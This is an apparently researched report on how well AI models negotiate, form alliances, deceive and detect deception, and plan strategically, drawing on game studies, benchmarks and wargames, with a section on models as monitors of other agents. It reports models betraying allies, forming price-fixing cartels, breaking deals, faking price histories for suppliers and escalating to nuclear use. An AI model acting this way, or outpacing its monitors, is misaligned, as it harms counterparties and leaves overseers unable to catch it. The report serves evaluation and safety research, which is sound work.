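In 1950, John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker, a four-player game that nobody can win without betraying an ally. In January 2026, an independent tester ran 162 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. GPT-OSS won 67% of the games that lasted about 17 turns, and Gemini won 9%. In games of about 54 turns, GPT-OSS's share fell to 10% and Gemini's rose to 90%.

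Gemini often offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", then later closed the bank and kept the chips. When four copies of Gemini played one another, they never proposed a bank. They took turns instead, and each won about a quarter of the games.

Gemini's opponents were not very good. One person who played against these models found that Kimi K2 kept losing track of who held which chips, so Gemini's 90% win rate is weak evidence that it could fool an alert person. The change in ranking between short and long games is more useful to evaluators, because a short test would have put the two leading models in the wrong order.

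In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models. They simplified the board game Risk to make it depend less on spatial reasoning and more on talk. Each of the four players has a secret goal of conquering two regions and sees only the territory they hold or border. Players can make private deals and send troops to help one another, but no deal is binding. Hidden-role games, by contrast, put players on teams from the start, so nobody has to form an alliance.

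Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each time against three AI agents. They won 41.5% of the games, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally matched. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions, and a mixed group of stronger and weaker models won 22%.

The people and Gemini got similar results in different ways. Gemini promised troops about 52 times per 100 deals, compared with about six times for the people. It accepted 80% of deals without a counteroffer, while the people accepted 56%. Gemini also kept more of its agreements, 78% compared with 65%.

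O'Neill and colleagues then changed how the mixed group of models played, using a larger set of starting positions. Banning negotiation cut an agent's win rate from 22.2% to 12.3%, which is good evidence that negotiating helps agents win. Telling the agent to bargain harder raised its win rate to 30.9%, and telling it to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Aggressive instructions helped in this game but not in Anthropic's market, perhaps because the opponents in this game agreed to almost any deal.

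Gemini played only against other models, so its result does not show that it can build coalitions among people. The human players were beginners with no tactical advice, and they also faced only models. None of these experiments tested a recent model against experienced diplomats, union organizers or party leaders.

Real coalitions also depend on binding commitments, such as signed treaties. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) identifies a gap in earlier tests, which seldom have several parties make such commitments one after another.

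### What changes from one generation to the next

Some parts of negotiation have improved abruptly. In the Yale tests, GPT-4.1 calculated the value of its deals correctly only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 99.6% of the time. Accuracy rose from 15.3% with Grok 3 to 93.5% with Grok 4. A negotiator that can't work out what an offer is worth will struggle to trade concessions on one issue for gains on another, so better arithmetic probably explains part of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 in value created.

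Progress has not been steady, though. GPT-5.2 made no arithmetic errors, but it created slightly less value than the older GPT-5. Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than GPT-4.1, which came out more than six months earlier.

Diplomacy scores have changed even less. On CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a leaderboard that collects public results, Gemini 3 Pro scores 60%, compared with 58% for the older o3 and 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is both older and smaller. Either models had improved little at this kind of game by late 2025, or the test does not distinguish well between strong models.

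*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 playing a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China. Games in which a model plays only itself can show how alliances form and collapse, but they can't settle how well the model negotiates and builds coalitions, because one of the copies will almost always win, however well or badly the model plays.

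Targeted training could bring faster gains. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes using a simulator's scores for price bargaining to train models. O'Neill and colleagues warn that a model trained against copies of itself may not learn to handle opponents with different goals and weaknesses. The newest models in any of these tests date from early 2026, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the results are better treated as a minimum for what models can do now.

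### Testing before release

No leading developer is known to include a negotiation or coalition test in its dangerous capability evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, notes that OpenAI prioritized biology for GPT-5. Anthropic reported tests of safeguards, honesty, user wellbeing and alignment for Claude Opus 4.6, but it ran Project Deal as research on commerce, not as a condition for releasing a model. Some developers report business simulations that include haggling with suppliers, but these measure profit and have no safety threshold.

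Duffy and colleagues spent between $15 and $250 per model on their Diplomacy benchmark, so cost does not explain the absence of even a basic test. Recruiting skilled human opponents would cost far more, and a developer would still have to decide what score to treat as dangerous.

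## Are models better at deceiving than at detecting deception?

Researchers usually compare these abilities with hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly work against the others, who try to identify them. The same model can play either side, so researchers can score it as both a deceiver and a detector. A 2025 study of the game Among Us found that newer models had become much better at deceiving but hardly any better at detecting deception. Later studies have consistently found that models are poor at spotting lies from words alone, but their results conflict on whether deception improves faster than detection.

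### The Among Us experiment

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play a text version of the video game *Among Us*, which is set on a spaceship. Five of the seven players are crewmates with small jobs to finish. The other two are impostors, who know each other's role and kill crewmates while pretending to work. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to throw out. The crewmates win if they finish every job or vote out both impostors, and the impostors win if they kill enough crewmates or 50 steps pass. The models received only the rules, with no examples of deception.

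The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, filling the seven seats at random. Each model earned two Elo ratings, one from its games as an impostor and one from its games as a crewmate. An Elo rating is a score computed from wins and losses that predicts the chance of one player beating another. Every model started at 1500. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

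*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*C* − *R*)/400))

where *R* is the impostor's rating and *C* is the crewmates' average rating. For an impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500, the exponent is −0.25, and *E* comes to 0.64. After the game, the rating changes to

*R* + *K* × (*S* − *E*)

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K*, here 32, sets how far one game can move a rating. The impostor gains 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, if it wins and loses 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5, if it doesn't. Its rating will therefore settle near 1600 only if it really does win about 64% of such games.

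Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models, but their detection ratings were about the same as those of smaller models without reasoning training. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted both ratings against release dates, newer models had higher ratings only for deception. In a separate set of 400 games between two models, the larger Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

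The game assigns the impostor's role, so it measures capability. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) instead counted how often models misled another player without being told to.

### What the ratings can hide

The game's rules may favor one side, so a model with a deception rating of 1600 and a detection rating of 1500 isn't necessarily better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In Avalon, another hidden-role game, the honest players have to infer roles from sparse clues, while their opponents start out fully coordinated (*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, 2026). A better test is whether a newer model beats an older one by more as an impostor than as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso make that comparison, but their experimental design probably exaggerates the difference.

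One model makes up half of a team of impostors but only a fifth of a team of crewmates. Suppose that a team is as strong as the average of its members, and that a new model is 100 points better than the others at both deceiving and detecting. It would make a team of impostors 50 points stronger and a team of crewmates only 20 points stronger. Its deception and detection ratings would rise by about those amounts, although it had improved equally at both. The ratings will understate gains in detection as long as four crewmates who detect poorly can outvote one who detects well, even though real teams are not simple averages.

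Winning also takes more than lying. About 77% of the actions in the games that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso analyzed involved no speech, and crewmates can win by finishing their jobs without identifying anyone. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 played every role. Impostors who used more deceptive language were not reliably more likely to win. The number of impostors and whether the crew's discussions ended in an ejection strongly affected who won, while the amount of talk had almost no effect. The study shows that win rate is a loose measure of deception, but it can't show whether a more skillful liar would win more often, because every player was the same model.

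Elo ratings in general can reflect and even reinforce biases in the data behind them, as Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) showed in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also plot their deception ratings on two different scales, one from 1500 to 1900 and the other from 1350 to 1650, so the direction of their finding is more trustworthy than its size.

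### Other games, other answers

A study from the same month found the opposite. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify one killer. They compared each model's results with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Deception and detection both improved roughly in line with general ability, but detection improved faster.

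The design of the games may explain much of the disagreement. In Mafia the villagers have no tasks to finish, so they can win only by voting out the killer. Engels and colleagues also seem to have given all five villager seats to the same model, so a model that was better at detecting deception improved the whole team. But this could inflate detection scores, because the five copies might just pick out the player who sounds different.

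An independent tester checked for that problem in a simpler game with five players and one hidden liar. Four copies of Grok 4.1 Fast played with the older and weaker Claude Haiku 3. They voted Haiku out in 23 of 50 games when it was the liar, but in only 5 of 50 when everyone was honest, so Grok was evidently responding to more than an unfamiliar style. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger liar, won all 20 of its games as the liar against Grok, but only five of nine against copies of itself, with one draw. These samples are small, but they suggest that a detector needs to be nearly as capable as the model it is trying to catch.

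Several groups have tested models on Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia. The startup Foaster had each pair of seven models from 2025 play ten matches, and rated the models separately as wolves and villagers in *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*. GPT-5 was the strongest overall and as a wolf. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second overall and did particularly well as a villager, according to the news site The Decoder, but was erratic as a wolf. Deceiving and detecting deception therefore seem to be partly separate skills, although results for models from a single year can't show which is improving faster.

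The Werewolf results also suggest that lies become harder to maintain as evidence accumulates. Between the first and second day of a game, the rate of successful manipulation as a wolf fell from 60% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53% to 30% for Kimi K2, but stayed at 93% for GPT-5.

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure detection more directly by having players judge every statement in 100 games of Werewolf. The players were right 52% of the time, and the wolves won 70 games to the villagers' 10. This is weak evidence because speakers labeled their own statements as deceptive or not, and ordinary villagers, who had little to hide, labeled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive. The paper's figures also differ between sections. The abstract gives 7,320 statements, with wolves making deceptive ones in 31% of turns, while the results section covers 324 statements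 and gives an overall deception rate of 69%.

Newer models have played these games, but the results don't settle the question. Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to their Game Arena in February 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Every model plays both sides, but the leaderboard combines the results into a single rating. The 2026 Avalon study gives win rates by role against GPT-5.4, but it was designed to test a way to train agents and did not compare successive generations of models. No one appears to have repeated the Among Us comparison with models from 2026.

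### Can models tell when people are lying?

Another way to test detection is to give models statements by real people, some of which are false. These tests involve no teams or votes, so the score depends only on the model's judgments.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge 700 statements from five earlier datasets. The statements included denials of cheating, opinions about friends, trial testimony and hotel reviews. The models judged each statement with and without access to research papers on one of seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgments, they were right 54.6% of the time without the papers and 54.5% with them. People are right about 54% of the time, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025).

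The papers changed how trusting the models were. The models judged 32% of statements to be true with one theory and 88% with another, but neither theory made them much more accurate. Prompting can evidently make a model more suspicious without making it better at detecting lies. Accuracy also varied by model, so some newer models may be better at detecting lies than the average.

Two earlier studies allow a rough comparison over time. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

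| Study | Judges | Correct | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz and Hancock, 2024 | People | 50–53% | 59–64% |
| Markowitz and Hancock, 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard | About the same as people | 67–99% |
| Markowitz and Levine, 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.7% at best | Too many about friends, too few in cheating interviews |
| Markowitz and Levine, 2026 | Four models, without research papers | 54.6% | 59.7% |

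Models have become less gullible, but they don't seem to have become much better at distinguishing lies from truth. The studies used different statements and prompts, which could hide a small improvement, but probably not one as large as models have made in mathematics or coding.

Some scores are much higher. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, GPT-4o judged nearly 80% of trial testimony correctly, but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. However, researchers often have to infer who lied in court from the outcome of the case, so a model may score well by recognizing a weak defense rather than a lie.

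Software trained on labeled examples also does better than a model that is simply asked for its judgment. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 such classifiers from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Large language models did no better than older methods. Their estimated accuracy, adjusted for other differences between studies, was 78.7%, compared with 79.9% for simple statistical models. Classifiers lost nearly five percentage points when researchers tested them on a dataset they had not been trained on.

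Methods in which people check by hand for particular signs of lying also reach about 70%, so Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75%. They attribute much of this ceiling to the field's research methods, since only about one in eight reports used statements whose truth anyone could verify. A simpler possible explanation is that a short statement often doesn't contain enough information to reveal a lie. In that case even a far more capable model would do little better, and flat detection scores would reflect the limits of the test more than those of the model. According to Levine's theory, the best ways to catch a liar are evidence and confessions, which these tests don't allow.

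### Models as monitors

People increasingly use models to check the work of other agents, so it matters whether models improve faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. Engels and colleagues describe having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones as a key proposal for controlling future systems. Kelly presents Werewolf as research toward agents that protect people from bad actors.

If deception does improve faster, upgrading the monitor along with the agent won't be enough. Suppose a monitor and an agent start evenly matched, and each new generation adds 100 Elo points to the agent's ability to deceive and 20 to the monitor's ability to detect. After three generations the agent is 240 points ahead, and the monitor's chance of catching it has fallen from 50% to 20%.

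Faster improvement in detection than in deception would not guarantee safety. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in Mafia games, but they estimate that oversight would succeed only 13.5% of the time against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, even with the best possible chain of monitors, each checking a slightly stronger one. The estimate comes from a parlor game, though, and real monitors can inspect an agent's files and actions as well as what it says.

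Fraud is also hard to detect because most people are honest. Suppose that one message in 100 is fraudulent and that a detector judges 74.4% of both honest and fraudulent messages correctly. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag about 74 of the 100 frauds along with about 2,534 honest messages, so only about 3% of its warnings would be right. Loconte and colleagues found that when 90% of the statements were of one kind, existing classifiers averaged 83.6% accuracy, worse than the 90% a program would get by always giving the more common answer. Michigan State University (2025) said that one aim of the experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash was to caution professionals against relying on language models to detect lies.

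Monitors may do much better if they can read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it produces an answer. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the activations of Phi-4 as it answered questions under instructions to be honest or dishonest. On statements from the game Among Us, these probes scored a deceptive statement higher than an honest one more than 95% of the time. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo and Yoo, 2025), probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on those with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on reasoning models. At least among these fairly small models, deception became easier to detect from activations as the models improved.

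Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might be detecting a model's role as impostor rather than its deception. Probes also require access to the model's internals. A developer has this access for its own agents, but a bank dealing with a stranger's agent has only the agent's messages and any records it can check them against.

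## How good are models at strategy over long periods?

People often use "long-horizon" ability to mean finishing a long task, planning under uncertainty or outplaying opponents who adapt. Researchers have tested models on versions of all three, but only the last is strategy in the full sense. A company that wants to sell a new product in a market dominated by a rival needs all three abilities. It has to build the product, which may take months. It has to guess how many people will buy it, whether its costs will rise and whether a new law will interfere. And it has to deal with the rival, which may cut prices or sign exclusive deals with the best suppliers once it learns of the plan.

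### Finishing long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well models finish long tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which a model has a 50% success rate. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow people distort less than they would an ordinary average. Most tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Each model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

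METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. One way to write it is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 20% chance of finishing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of finishing a half-hour one.

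The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

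According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew a little under fourfold a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours by the end of the year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

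Estimates of individual models' time horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's older task set had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous blog post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the pace of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. The main remaining doubt is whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could distort the pace too.

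Doubling a time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For these systems, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as 30-minute tasks, so raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent models are all past that easier range, so it doesn't explain their progress.

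On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, but they do less well at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style time horizons, estimated from models' general benchmark scores, with companies' internal figures. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

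Part of that gap may arise because METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. An employee who knows the code might finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day. But METR finds that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

METR has begun testing models on tasks that no program can score. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on these too, though the results are much less impressive. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models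 were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### What a long coding task leaves out

Finishing a long software task requires some of the skills a strategist needs, such as remembering what has already failed and recovering from mistakes. But a bug does not react to attempts to fix it, while a strategist's opponents may notice the plan and respond. A model can also usually undo a failed fix, run the tests again and try something different, whereas a fraudster who has made a bank suspicious cannot reverse that.

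Opponents can also exploit weaknesses that don't show up in a model's average score. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which averages to roughly 50%. An opponent who could work out which situations the model always lost, and steer every encounter toward them, could beat it every time.

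Real strategy also takes calendar time. If a model does work in an afternoon that would take a person 27 hours, that doesn't show it can keep a plan secret for six months, wait for a rival to make a mistake, and drop the plan when circumstances change. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so they give the model little reason to wait.

Strategic ability may not be doubling every 3.6 months. Developers get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and learns from its successes. This works best when a program can check each attempt quickly. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. A political campaign, for example, takes months to produce a result, and people then disagree about what caused it.

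### Planning under uncertainty

Planning under uncertainty requires estimating how likely various events are, and researchers can test that part of it by asking models to forecast. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

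| Season | Bots' score per question | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots nearly closed a large gap in about a year. Before that they had been falling further behind, perhaps because each season has different questions and opponents. The best people still have a small edge as individuals. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are much weaker than the leading ones, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

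AI has done about as well or slightly better in other contests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with a company that builds forecasting bots, but had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

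Specialized systems from forecasting startups usually set these records. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialized systems.

The best AI systems now have the kind of forecasting scores that Shevlane and colleagues proposed as evidence of skill at political strategy, but forecasting is only part of that skill. A planner also has to decide which questions matter, while in a forecasting contest someone else has chosen the question and written the rules for settling it. The contestant's forecast also has no effect on the event, whereas a party leader who predicts that an ally will defect can act on that prediction, and the ally may respond.

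A planner mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a rival is to cut prices if a company launches in spring, and how likely if it waits until autumn. Alexander puts these first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting. They are hard to score because the company can launch only once, so nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. The contests therefore show that AI can judge odds about as well as skilled people, but not that it can use those judgments to choose a good plan.

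### Running a business against rivals

Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, requires models to forecast, plan and deal with other agents. The second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. The model finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week. The game ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

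Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or make an attractive offer and then change the terms. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored only on its own balance. The table combines the leaderboard with newer results from *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The competitive figures are averages from four games among those three models.

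| Model | Balance when playing alone | Balance against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Did not play |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Did not play |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Did not play |

As new models have set records in the solo game, the best balance has risen by about $822 a month. But a company's newer model doesn't always earn more. For example, Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools steadily all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Weaker models lose money because they don't bargain, don't vet suppliers, or stop following their strategy.

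There is no proper human comparison. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, gives a human baseline of $63,000, but this seems to be Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn rather than the result of a person playing. If the estimate is right, even GPT-6 Astra earns only a quarter of what is possible, and models would take almost five years to close the gap at the present rate of improvement.

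The solo game mainly tests whether a model can finish a long task. Epoch AI says the aim is to measure reliability over a long period. Suppliers can be hostile, but no competitor is trying to take the model's customers. The competitive version comes closer to testing strategy. All three models earned less in it than they did alone. GPT-6 Sol's balance was 27% lower, Grok's was 25% lower and Opus 5.5's was 12% lower.

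GPT-6 Sol won three of the four competitive games. That alone is weak evidence, because one of three equally good players would win at least three of four games about a third of the time. Its lead of more than $2,400 makes luck a less likely explanation. But it was also far ahead when playing alone, so it may have won by running its machine well, without any clever strategy against its rivals.

The models' emails contain more direct evidence of strategic behavior. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in an early competition. In a later one, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The model may have planned from the start to keep its rivals' prices high and undercut them, or it may have decided to lower its own price only when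 sales were slow. A test that records only balances can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the September games, the three models did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about what they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. This is evidence of a propensity to deceive under particular instructions, since Andon Labs tells each model that it will be judged solely on its final balance. It doesn't show that the lies were profitable, or that they would have worked on human suppliers, who could sue or warn other traders.

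### Nuclear crises and other wargames

The opponent matters more in wargames. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced its intended move and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. The models did bluff, and they reasoned at length about what the other side believed and how it would react.

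The models were much worse at ending a crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender or make a real concession, even when losing badly. Threats led to escalation more often than they made the other side back down. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a tester who ran only one kind of game would have badly misjudged it.

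It is hard to say how much of this was poor strategy. As far as the models knew, nobody would really die, and a player who wants to win a game has less reason to avoid nuclear war than a president, so the simulation is better evidence of propensity than of capability. Payne used one model from each company and no human players, so the games don't show how performance changes across generations or how the models would do against an experienced diplomat or general. The Diplomacy and Risk experiments didn't pit recent models against experts either, and their games last hours rather than months.

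Researchers have tested models most thoroughly on finishing long tasks, using more than 200 tasks and measuring how long people take on most of them. They have also tested forecasting well, against strong professionals and over several seasons, but not how well models use forecasts to choose a plan. The evidence on outplaying opponents who adapt comes from a few games, nearly all among AI models, and nobody has measured how a current model would do against a skilled human opponent over weeks or months.

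## Do academic scores predict social and strategic ability?

There is little direct evidence on how models bargain, form alliances and outplay opponents, but developers run dozens of inexpensive tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics on every new model. If a single underlying ability drives both academic and social performance, these academic scores already show roughly how well a new model would negotiate or deceive.

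### The case for a single factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models, the median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis or a similar method called principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread. They find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If this sum accounts for most of the variation and every test has a positive weight, they call it a general factor.

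The size of the factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate. In the simplest case, where every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Four tests that all correlate at 0.9 give (1 + 2.7) / 4, or 92.5%. Four unrelated tests give 25%.

Real scores are much closer to the first case. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% across 19 models on five benchmarks. An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), identified three factors, but *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*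 (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one that accounted for about 66% of the variation across 591 models.

Epoch AI has turned the pattern into a forecasting tool, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 on its scale and GPT-5 is 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* should score

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

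on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a model at 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%.

Unlike a simple ranking, this formula predicts a level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The paper also used about 60% of the models in METR's time-horizon data to estimate how capability relates to the length of task a model can finish. That relationship explained 85% of the variation in the remaining models' time horizons (on a logarithmic scale).

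An evaluator could calibrate a negotiation test in the same way, by running it on a few dozen models and then using the index to predict later models' scores. This would work even if social and academic ability were different things, as long as they rose together. Some trends fit this pattern. As academic scores climbed, models overtook elite debaters and nearly caught up with professional forecasters.

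### One ability, or one budget?

A general factor shows that scores rise together but doesn't explain why. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once.

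The deep and contingent worlds produce nearly the same benchmark data but have different implications for safety testing. In a deep world, a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at manipulation, even if no one intended it. In a contingent world, its skill at manipulation depends on what its developer trained it to do, so we can infer little about it from a math score.

In Epoch AI's broad collection of benchmarks, the first component captured only about half of the variation in scores. A second component was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at working as agents on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced math. The top five models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

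This is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that recent Claude models still did better at software than their general index score would suggest, though their shortfall in math may be narrowing. Coding and mathematics have a lot in common, so if a developer's priorities can make a model better at one than the other, they could more easily make its bargaining ability differ from both.

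### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves open

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that academic scores and scores on some social test correlate at 0.8 across models. Academic scores would then explain 64% of the variation in social scores (0.8 squared), leaving 36% unexplained.

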